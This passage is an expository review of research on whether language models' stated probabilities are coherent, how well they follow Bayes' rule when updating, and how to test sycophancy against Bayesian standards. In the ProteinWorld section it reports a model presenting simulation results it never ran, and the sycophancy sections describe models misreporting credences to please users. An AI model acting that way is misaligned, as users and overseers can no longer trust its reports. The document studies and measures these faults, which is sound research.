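| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The least coherent model had an average gap about 4.5 times that of the most coherent. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it. Gemini's incoherence largely persisted across wordings and differed from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to every answer would not remove it. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large gaps.

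All the models were close to coherent on the simpler calculations, where the prompt stated every probability. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from claims with several linked parts and evidence expressed in words such as "usually".

GPT-6.1 Sol's two figures differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, with a median difference of 0.3. These answers came from separate conversations, where Goldstein expects incoherence. Reasoning models can therefore come close to coherence without seeing their earlier answers, at least on these problems. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when a question's wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. Every model did some reasoning, so the experiment does not show what would happen without any.

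More incoherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Within each model, the rank correlation between the gap and the error in the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap. The gap is still a useful sign of error, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

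The gap between the direct and implied answers doesn't show which one to trust. The implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with implied ones would make these probabilities obey the law but would often make them less accurate. As with the earlier repairs to incoherent credences, whether accuracy improves depends on the direction of the change.

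### Coherence within one conversation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, either in separate conversations or all in one. They used 30 scenarios, ten to test each of three rules. The probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should sum to 1, a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

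In separate conversations, the models violated almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. They also fell markedly for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect when they put all 14 stock questions in one prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would cause.

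Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting representation that keeps separate conversations consistent. Goldstein also accepts that answers within one conversation can be coherent, because a model that has already given 30% for A and 40% for B can calculate that it should give 70% for "A or B".

But this kind of coherence doesn't show that the model had a settled degree of belief before the first question. In Goldstein's example, a model that is asked about A first gives 30%, which fits only P1, so it then gives 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If it is asked about "A or B" first, it gives 30%, which rules out P1. It then gives 10% for one of A and B and 20% for the other. Both conversations are coherent, but their probabilities for "A or B" differ by 40 percentage points because the questions came in a different order.

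### Whose credences should cohere

Whether such disagreements are irrational depends on whether both conversations belong to one believer. The dominance theorem applies to any list of credences, even if different people hold them. The technician's initial credence of 0.5 that the machine is faulty and the colleague's credence of 0.9 that it is sound sum to 1.4, and credences of 0.3 and 0.7 are more accurate than this pair whether or not the machine is faulty. But neither person has made a mistake, because the theorem shows irrationality only when the credences belong to one believer at one time.

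Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review candidates for that believer in a language model. One is the model itself, meaning its design and weights. David Chalmers rejects this partly because the model behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs seems to fit it. Another is the hardware, but successive parts of one conversation may run in different cities, and a single chip can process many conversations at once. A third is the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers prefers a variant of this that continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through.

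Beckmann and Butlin defend the single conversation as a candidate for the believer, because a transformer's attention carries much more information from one token to the next than the written words do, and none of this extra information passes between separate conversations. They also take seriously two views on which the believer is a persona, a character such as a helpful assistant that training and instructions lead a model to adopt. The persona could exist within a single conversation or belong to the model as a whole.

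If the believer exists only within a conversation, most of the violations that Filbry and colleagues found are disagreements between different believers, but if the believer is a character that the same model plays for every user, they are inconsistencies in what one believer believes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent. Alternatively, a model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but not always say what it believes.

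The stock experiment is harder to explain as a disagreement between believers. In the original version, each prompt gave the past returns before the question. A transformer's processing of earlier text doesn't depend on later text, so the model's internal state after reading the returns was essentially the same in all 14 sessions, though each session asked a different question. If that state already contained credences about the next day's return, either those credences were incoherent or the answers didn't accurately reflect them.

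Perhaps the model had no such credences until it read a question and began to reason. To investigate this, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, copied the conversation several times at that point, and elicited a belief from each copy. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning. A model can therefore have different credences at different points in a single conversation, so a test of coherence has to specify when they should cohere.

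Whether a model's forecasts come from one believer or many matters less to someone who acts on them. A company that placed bets using forecasts from thousands of separate conversations would be open to the same guaranteed losses either way.

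## How models revise stated probabilities when given evidence

A model's probabilities can be coherent before and after evidence arrives, even if the change between them makes no sense. To test the change, researchers compare the new probability with one calculated by Bayes' rule. That calculation needs a prior and likelihoods, and the result of the test can depend on whether these come from the model or from the problem.

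### Two standards for an update

One standard for judging a model's revised probability is internal consistency. The researcher asks the model for a prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, then checks whether its new probability follows from those numbers. The other standard is agreement with the posterior determined by the prior and likelihoods given in the prompt.

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a prompt gives the technician's original figures (a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4). The correct posterior after seeing the light is then 2/3. If a model takes the likelihoods to be 0.9 and 0.1 and gives a posterior of 0.9, its answer follows from its own numbers but is wrong. Another model might give the same wrong likelihoods when asked for them separately, yet answer 2/3 for the posterior. That answer is correct but inconsistent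 with the model's other answers, which imply 0.9.

Greaves and Wallace judge an updating plan by the reasoner's own prior, so their argument supports internal consistency but doesn't guarantee that conditionalizing on a bad prior will give accurate results. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues explain that this method compares a model's posterior over four hypotheses with the one implied by its own priors and likelihoods. The models' updates were nearly Bayesian with some ways of taking in evidence, but with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

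The machine example shows how this can happen. A model that stated likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 but moved only to 0.7 would break Bayes' rule given those likelihoods. But its expected squared penalty would be 0.001 above the minimum, compared with 0.054 above for a model that followed the rule and moved to 0.9.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested internal consistency using token probabilities. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favorite author. For each candidate, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, they measured:

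- *Prior*: the probability that "My favourite author is" continues with that name.
- *Likelihood*: the probability that the speaker, having named that author, goes on to say "I prefer reading social observers".
- *Posterior*: the probability of the name if the remark about social observers comes first.

For any two candidates, Bayes' theorem implies that

log(posterior ratio) − log(prior ratio) = log(likelihood ratio)

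The left side is the observed update and the right side is the predicted one. Comparing two names at a time avoids having to list every possible author.

Suppose a model initially gives Austen a probability of 0.02 and Shakespeare 0.08, and the remark is six times as probable from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of Shakespeare. The ratio of Austen to Shakespeare should rise from 1/4 to 6/4. If the model's new probabilities are 0.03 and 0.06, the ratio has only doubled, to 1/2. Measured as the change in the log of the ratio, the predicted update is ln 6, or 1.79, and the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69.

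The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between predicted and observed updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it from 6,460 comparisons in ten categories, for pretrained models from five families. It was positive for every model and rose with size in every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Across models, the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.906.

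| Model family | Weights (billions) | Updates in the right direction | Gradient | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.351 | 0.477 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.329 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.381 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.390 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.482 | 0.743 |

The gradient is the slope of the best-fit line of observed updates against predicted ones. It would be 1 for a model that updated by conditionalization, but it was below 1 for every model, so they all updated too little.

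The correlation between predicted and observed updates cannot reveal that a model's updates are all too small by the same factor. Suppose a model always changes its log odds by half the right amount. If the predicted updates are 2, 1 and −1, the observed ones are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, so the correlation is 1. If this model starts with a credence of 0.5 and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, it should move to 0.9, but it multiplies the odds by only 3 and ends at 0.75.

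Imran and colleagues considered using the average squared difference between predicted and observed updates, which would reveal the error. But a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score on that measure, because its predicted and observed updates would all be zero. They chose the correlation because it doesn't reward such uninformative predictions.

The gradient has a weakness too, since it mixes the size of the updates with their scatter. It equals the coefficient multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to the spread of the predicted ones. For the largest Qwen model, that ratio is 0.482/0.743, or 0.65, and it lies between 0.50 and 0.74 for the ten models whose figures Imran and colleagues list. The ratio rises with model size in three families and falls in the other two. Larger models therefore followed the pattern of the predicted updates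 more closely, but the size of their updates was not consistently closer to the predicted size.

The likelihood comes from a text that names the author first, and the posterior from a text that names the author last. People who write in these two orders may differ, so even an ideal predictor of text might not satisfy Bayes' theorem exactly. The gradient was lower for less probable evidence. Imran and colleagues do not know why the models under-updated.

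### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues used a separate task for each standard. In Twenty Questions, which tests internal consistency, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and, after each answer, gives the probability that each candidate fits all the answers so far. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives the model's posterior.

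The researchers also asked the model how likely each answer to each question was for each animal. Starting from an equal prior for every animal, multiplying these likelihoods together gives the posterior that the model should have, given its own beliefs about the animals. The test doesn't penalize a model for treating penguins as flying birds if it does so every time.

ProteinWorld tests whether a model's stated probabilities match the posterior that the problem implies. Each run takes place in an invented world with eight kinds of protein, which no training text describes. The prompt gives a prior and explains how hidden properties are distributed within each kind of protein and how the results of six available experiments depend on those properties. The model chooses an experiment, receives the result and states a new posterior, up to six times. A formula gives the exact answer in the simple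 version, but in the hard version the properties depend on each other in complicated ways, so a good approximation requires simulation.

Filbry and colleagues measured errors in updating by calculating the KL divergence between each model's posterior and the Bayesian posterior for the same evidence. They also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments, to show how much worse the models did by the end of a run because of these errors.

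Without reasoning, all five models tested had large errors on both tasks after a few pieces of evidence. Every model's final success, measured by the probability it assigned to the right answer, was at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian agent's. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final success was close to zero.

An example with four proteins shows a typical error. All four had the same prior. One measurement was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two, so Xylocorein's posterior should have been about 29/30, or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, as if the likelihood ratio were only 1.8. The model ranked the proteins correctly, but the log odds between the two moved only 17% as far as they should have.

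With reasoning, the same model gave exactly 0.967. The three models with a reasoning mode had almost no error on the simple version, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors on the simple protein problems came from arithmetic slips or running out of reasoning tokens. The models often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens. Reasoning also helped in Twenty Questions, where Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

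Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, but it reported results as if it had run one. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it used rough approximations. The table gives the model's posteriors after two experiments in one example. The Bayesian figures come from a simulation, so they contain a small sampling error.

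| Method | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
| Bayesian | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

The two zeros are especially harmful, because a conditionalizer can never raise a credence of zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its errors on the hard version fell almost to zero, and it did as well as the Bayesian agent. Not every model made up simulation results. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximating.

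These results are relevant to building systems that update. BED-LLM, an earlier method for Twenty Questions, uses a model only to estimate individual likelihoods and does the rest of the calculation outside it. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models did about as well when they carried out the whole procedure themselves.

### Updating over the course of a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games in which evidence arrives over many rounds. In the simplest game, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt gives each type's strategy. In one case, the first type plays action A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. Seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25.

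This factor is the same in round 15 as in round 1, so a conditionalizer would have a gradient of 1 in every round. A would still raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.69 but a credence of 0.95 only to 0.98.

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B and measured each model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes to predict the opponent's true type from the model's activations as it chose an action. They also asked the model directly for the opponent's type and used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, they trained a similar linear predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, and it identified the opponent's type no better than chance.

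In early rounds, updates in the models' decoded beliefs were much closer to Bayes' rule than updates in their reported beliefs. Both moved further from Bayes' rule as the game continued. By round 10, the coefficient for decoded beliefs was less than half its initial value. For Llama, the gradient started near 1 and fell, so the model increasingly under-reacted to new evidence.

The decline was faster in two more complex games, where the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by the third turn. One was a three-player form of poker, in which the models had to infer an opponent's card. The other was The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues and try to identify the player who doesn't know a secret word.

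Probes alone can't explain the decline, because GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern in the beliefs they reported. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned before answering. One possible cause is partial forgetting. In Llama's activations, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode, and those from the middle rounds were the hardest. If a model loses some earlier evidence whenever it takes in a new action, its net update will be too small, and it has more evidence to lose in later rounds.

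Sobotka and colleagues describe their measure as a test of self-consistency, but in the simplest game it combines the two standards, because the prior is the model's own while the likelihoods come from the strategies in the prompt. A model that consistently misread those strategies would score poorly. In the other games, the language model playing the opponent provides the likelihoods by giving the probability of its action for each card or role it might have had.

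Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, also found under-updating in poker. They compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's stated beliefs with two Bayesian calculations, one based only on the cards and the other on both the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation.

### Calculating a posterior and acting on it

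In ProteinWorld, the model is given every number it needs in the prompt and has to calculate a posterior. A model that succeeds can carry out a Bayesian calculation. Conditionalization also requires a person's credence to change when the evidence arrives, whether or not anyone asks about it, and the new credence to guide later answers and choices. A student might calculate 2/3 for the machine in an exam and still treat a lit warning light at work as proof of a fault.

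Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how well models' decisions match the probabilities they state. They gave models records of past cases and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of an outcome in a new case and for a decision with stated costs. They then divided the loss from bad decisions into two parts: the loss from acting on the stated probability when it differs from the correct one, and the loss, or sometimes gain, from choosing an action other than the best one given the stated probability. Suppose repairing a machine is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 0.6, and the correct probability is 2/3. A model that says 0.65 but doesn't recommend a repair has a loss only of the second kind.

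On problems with at most one relevant feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no losses from inaccurate probabilities or from decisions that didn't fit their probabilities when they reasoned. With more features, most of their loss came from inaccurate probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made decisions that didn't fit its stated probabilities, even on the easy problems. When the researchers told it the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that any remaining mismatch between the probability it states in one prompt and the decision it makes in another comes mainly from basing the decision on a different probability.

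Some of the inaccuracy depended on which posterior counted as correct. The true probability depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt didn't say so. The measured losses were smaller when Sun and colleagues instead compared the answers with the frequencies for each specific combination of features. Past cases therefore don't determine a posterior without assumptions about how the cases arose.

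The strategic games provide more evidence of this gap. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best response to the decoded belief about an opponent's strategy would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the simplest games. Similarly, in *BayesBench*, which tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of outcomes that depended on those facts. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), reasoning greatly improved models' inferences from evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather.

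Capable reasoning models can evidently apply Bayes' rule, but they often fail to do so when the task doesn't call for an explicit calculation, and ordinary conversation rarely calls for one. For example, a user might mention that a machine's warning light is on and then ask whether to order a spare part. The message contains no prior or likelihoods and doesn't ask for a probability, so the model could answer without working out how likely a fault is. To test whether the model tends to update, a researcher could compare its advice in otherwise identical conversations with and without the remark about the light, and repeat the comparison with different costs for the part. The costs at which the advice changes would show the probability of a fault implied by the advice in each version.

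## How a conditionalizer should treat a user's opinion

A user might say that the machine is faulty instead of mentioning that a warning light is on. This statement is also evidence if people are more likely to make it when the machine is faulty. A model that becomes more confident of a fault after hearing it is therefore not necessarily being sycophantic. Sycophancy is shifting toward a user's view more than the user's statement warrants as evidence, so recognizing it requires knowing how large a shift is warranted.

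### What one assertion is worth

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 in a proposition X. Users assert X 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and otherwise deny it. If a user asserts X, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds rise from 2/3 to 1, so the credence should rise to 0.50. If the user denies X, the credence should fall to 0.31.

A model that moves to 0.80 instead raises the odds from 2/3 to 4, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. That ratio is correct only if users assert X six times as often when it is true as when it is false. Users who were right 86% of the time would meet this condition.

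When a user asserts X, the model learns that the user asserted X, not that X is true, so it should conditionalize on having received the assertion. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, supra-Bayesianism is the view that people should respond to expert testimony by conditionalizing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a way to test whether models distinguish learning a statement from learning that someone said it, by presenting the same statement both ways.

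A source's overall reliability may not be enough to fix the likelihood ratio. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the ratio for a source that proposes one of several answers. Compared with a particular rival answer, it is

r / ((1 − r) × v)

where r is the probability that the source is right, and v is the probability that it would propose this answer if it were wrong and the rival were true. Suppose users get a four-option question right 60% of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, v is 1/3 and the ratio is 4.5. For a misconception that accounts for three quarters of their errors, the ratio is only 2.

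The model's own prior does not appear in this formula because it already counts in the prior odds. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that nine models gave their initial views too little weight, multiplying their prior log odds by between 0.20 and 0.65 when a conditionalizer would use 1. Suppose a model's credence in X is 0.9 and a user's denial of X has a likelihood ratio of 2/3. The credence should fall to 0.86, but with a multiplier of 0.4 it would fall to 0.62. A model can therefore defer too much to a user even if it estimates users' reliability correctly.

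### Repetition and common sources

Suppose the user asserts X again. If they would have repeated it whether or not X was true, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence should stay at 0.50. A model that treats the repetition as an independent assertion will move to 0.60, and treating a third assertion the same way will take it to 0.69.

Some repetitions do carry information. Suppose the user checks a manual before repeating the claim, and would then repeat it 80% of the time if X is true and 60% of the time if X is false. The likelihood ratio is 4/3, so a credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.57.

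Several people who assert X may have got it from the same website. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much such reports are worth. In their model, a source is either right or wrong, and each report repeats what the source holds with some chance of error. They keep the reliability of a single report fixed and vary the correlation between different reports' being correct. For three users who are each right 60% of the time and all assert X, their model gives these results:

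| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent assertions | Credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Counting each source once is exactly right only in the last row. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to do this, using prompts that stated how the reports depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their average squared distance from the correct posterior rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly would give an error of 0.044, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly exact. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies.

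Models do less well when they have to judge for themselves whether repetition matters. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on two identical tables from one social media source that conflicted with a table from a government source. All the models tended to prefer the repeated information. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice reduced this preference but did not eliminate it.

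### Other people's credences

People also express opinions as degrees of confidence. Suppose two colleagues both started with a credence of 0.40 in X and have each moved to 0.50. If they saw the same evidence, someone who shares their prior and learns their credences should also move to 0.50. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 2.25 and that person should move to 0.60, which is higher than either colleague's credence. Shared evidence should be counted only once, so a user who got an opinion from the model's earlier answer gives the model no new evidence about X.

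Averaging the two credences gives 0.50 in both cases. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. It may be a fair way to settle on a group's view, but it is not in general the right way to learn from other people. They discuss two other methods, and which one to use depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information.

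The simulations mentioned earlier come from Douven and Wenmackers's *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017). The members of each group started with the same prior, tossed coins with the same bias, and averaged their credences only with members who held similar views. The rival to conditionalization multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, adds a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For nine of the eleven possible biases, some version of this rule led to a lower average Brier penalty than conditionalization did, however widely the conditionalizers averaged.

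The two colleagues' case shows how this can happen. With a prior of 0.40 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a bonus of 0.1 for X gives a credence of 0.59 instead of 0.50. If both colleagues use this rule on their separate evidence and then average, they end at 0.59, close to the correct 0.60, whereas conditionalizing and then averaging leaves them at 0.50. The bonus makes each of them overreact, which happens to compensate for the averaging.

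Pettigrew replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people should conditionalize on other people's credences too. The members of these groups know each other's priors and updating rules, so they can infer from a person's credence what evidence that person saw. The accuracy theorems then apply to the whole procedure. People can sometimes use a shortcut, which is to take the geometric mean of their credences and rescale. According to Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling*, this gives the same result as conditionalizing if a restrictive set of conditions holds. In the colleagues' case, the shortcut works if they pool their credences in detailed possibilities that specify what each of them observed. Pooling only their credences in X would again give 0.50.

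This reply seems good for the simulated groups. A model usually has less information, because users seldom state their priors or describe all their evidence. It then has to estimate how often people who express such opinions are right.

### When yielding is coherent

Conditionalization sets no limit on how reliable a model may take users to be. If a model thinks users are right 86% of the time, its credence in X should move from 0.40 to 0.80 when a user asserts X, and to 0.10 when a user denies it. The expected-accuracy argument supports this plan because expected accuracy is calculated from the model's own prior, and the dominance argument doesn't rule the plan out.

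The plan can still do badly in practice. If users are right only 60% of the time, the plan trusts them too much, and its expected squared penalty is 0.066 above the minimum. Ignoring users altogether would put the penalty only 0.009 above the minimum, about one-seventh as much.

It may seem irrational for a model to move toward whichever side the user takes, but a conditionalizer does this whenever users' opinions carry some information. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in X and moves to 0.95 if the user agrees and 0.30 if the user disagrees. The prior lies between the two posteriors, so it is a weighted average of them and satisfies the mixture principle. For a conditionalizer, the weights must also be the probabilities it gave to agreement and disagreement beforehand. If w is the probability of agreement,

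0.95w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.9

so w is about 0.92. The model's updates are consistent only if it expected the user to agree about 92% of the time. They also imply that users assert X 97% of the time when it is true and 46% of the time when it is false. Disagreement would then be rare and strong evidence, dividing the odds of X by 21, while agreement would only about double them.

If the model had assigned a probability of only 0.5 to the user agreeing, its expected credence after hearing from the user would be 0.625. This is much lower than its current credence, and no conditionalizer can expect to become less confident on average.

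### Three faults and how to tell them apart

Suppose again that a model starts with a credence of 0.40 and the correct likelihood ratio is 1.5. After a user asserts X, the model tells the user that the probability of X is 0.80. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Fault | Likelihood ratio the model assigns to the assertion | Credence after the assertion | Probability given to the user |
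|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent update | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherent update from a false view of users | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misreport of an unchanged credence | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the model moves much further than its own likelihood ratio supports. In the second, it conditionalizes correctly but needs better information about users. In the third, it updates slightly too little, since its credence should have risen to 0.50, but the main problem is that it misreports its credence.

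A model might misreport even if nobody rewards agreement directly. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theory in which sycophancy can appear when users are more likely to check answers that surprise them. A model that benefits from looking reliable can then gain by giving answers closer to what the user expects. Bold answers are a sign of reliability in this theory, so a model that is less reliable than advertised may instead exaggerate its disagreement with the user.

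We cannot distinguish these faults from each other, or from a correct update, just by measuring how closely a model's answers follow users' opinions. *Pander Score* (2026) defines sycophancy as the sensitivity of the credence expressed in a response to the credence expressed in the user's prompt. In the example, a conditionalizer's credence would be 0.50 after the user asserts the claim and 0.31 after the user denies it, so the right sensitivity is above zero.

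#### Asking for the likelihoods

Before giving the model a user's opinion, a researcher can ask it how likely a user is to assert X overall, if X is true, and if X is false. If the model's prior for X is 0.40 and it gives likelihoods of 0.6 if X is true and 0.4 if X is false, the overall probability should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The researcher can then calculate the posterior that these answers imply, which is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.50. If the model instead moves to 0.80 in every setting, its update is incoherent. Moving to 0.80 would be coherent if the model's likelihood ratio were 6 instead of 1.5, and the researcher could then check that ratio against records of how often users are right.

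#### Changing who speaks

The researcher can also attribute the same opinion to someone else. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a third party as a control. A conditionalizer should respond differently to a user and a stranger only if their assertions have different likelihood ratios.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four leading models on exam questions the models had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied the claim's source. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible outside sources much more often than either. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

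This is the right general pattern for a conditionalizer, but Shapira and colleagues counted changed answers, so we can't tell whether each shift was the right size. The user's extra influence might be sycophancy, or the models might have assumed that users know more about their own questions than an unidentified person does. Asking the models for their likelihoods separately for each speaker would help decide between these explanations.

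#### Repeating the opinion

If a user repeats an opinion without adding anything, any large further shift in the model's credence is suspect. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports on conversations in which a user pressed a particular answer up to three times. In the 2,453 cases where a model had adopted that answer by the end, it first gave way after the first push in 84.0%, the second in 9.3%, and the third in 6.6%. Double counting, or treating the repeated opinion as new evidence, can therefore explain at most a small part of these changes. It might not explain even all of the later ones, because a model whose credence is already near 0.50 could switch answers after a very small shift. Comparing the model's probabilities after each repetition would be more informative.

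#### Changing who sees the answer

A researcher can detect misreporting by comparing the probability a model reports to the user with the one it reports elsewhere. Both prompts must include the user's opinion, since a prompt without it would measure the model's prior. A model that reports 0.80 to the user and 0.40 to someone else is misreporting to at least one of them.

Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions, which is evidence against models hiding an unchanged credence specifically from the user. But the researchers also told models in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any incentive to please the user even when the user would see the answer. A model might also have learned a general habit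 of agreeing with stated opinions, in which case its reports would match across audiences without reflecting its credence. To test for this, a researcher could check whether the model's later decisions fit a credence of 0.80 or 0.40.

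## Measuring sycophantic shifts against Bayes' rule

*BASIL*, which uses a third party's opinion as a control, is the most direct attempt to test sycophancy against Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues asked models for all the probabilities needed to calculate a posterior. They measured how far a stated opinion shifted each model's probability estimate, and whether the shift was away from that posterior.

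### BASIL's tasks and measures

The three tasks have uncertain answers. In the first, a model reads part of a conversation and forecasts how it will end, such as whether a negotiation will produce a deal. In the second, it judges whether an action is moral, and in the third, whether a behavior is socially acceptable. Each item has an outcome X and evidence E. For the first two tasks, a GPT model wrote the evidence, for example that both speakers are willing to compromise. For the third, the evidence is the country where the behavior takes place.

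Atwell and colleagues asked the model for the probabilities of X, E, E given X, E given not-X, and X given E. They applied Bayes' theorem to the model's own prior and likelihoods to calculate the posterior it should have.

They asked for the actual posterior under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included no opinion and told the model to suppose that E was known. In the second, the prompt said that a person with a common first name believed X "because" of E. In the third, the user said the same thing in the first person.

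The first measure is the change in log odds between two conditions. If a model gives X a probability of 0.60 after a third party's opinion and 0.70 after the user's, the extra shift for the user is 0.44 in log odds. The second measure, the error, is the root mean square difference between the model's stated posteriors and those calculated with Bayes' rule. The table gives results for direct questions about six models, all small or since replaced.

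| Model | Shift from no opinion to third party | Extra shift for the user | Error with no opinion | Change in error with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.31 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

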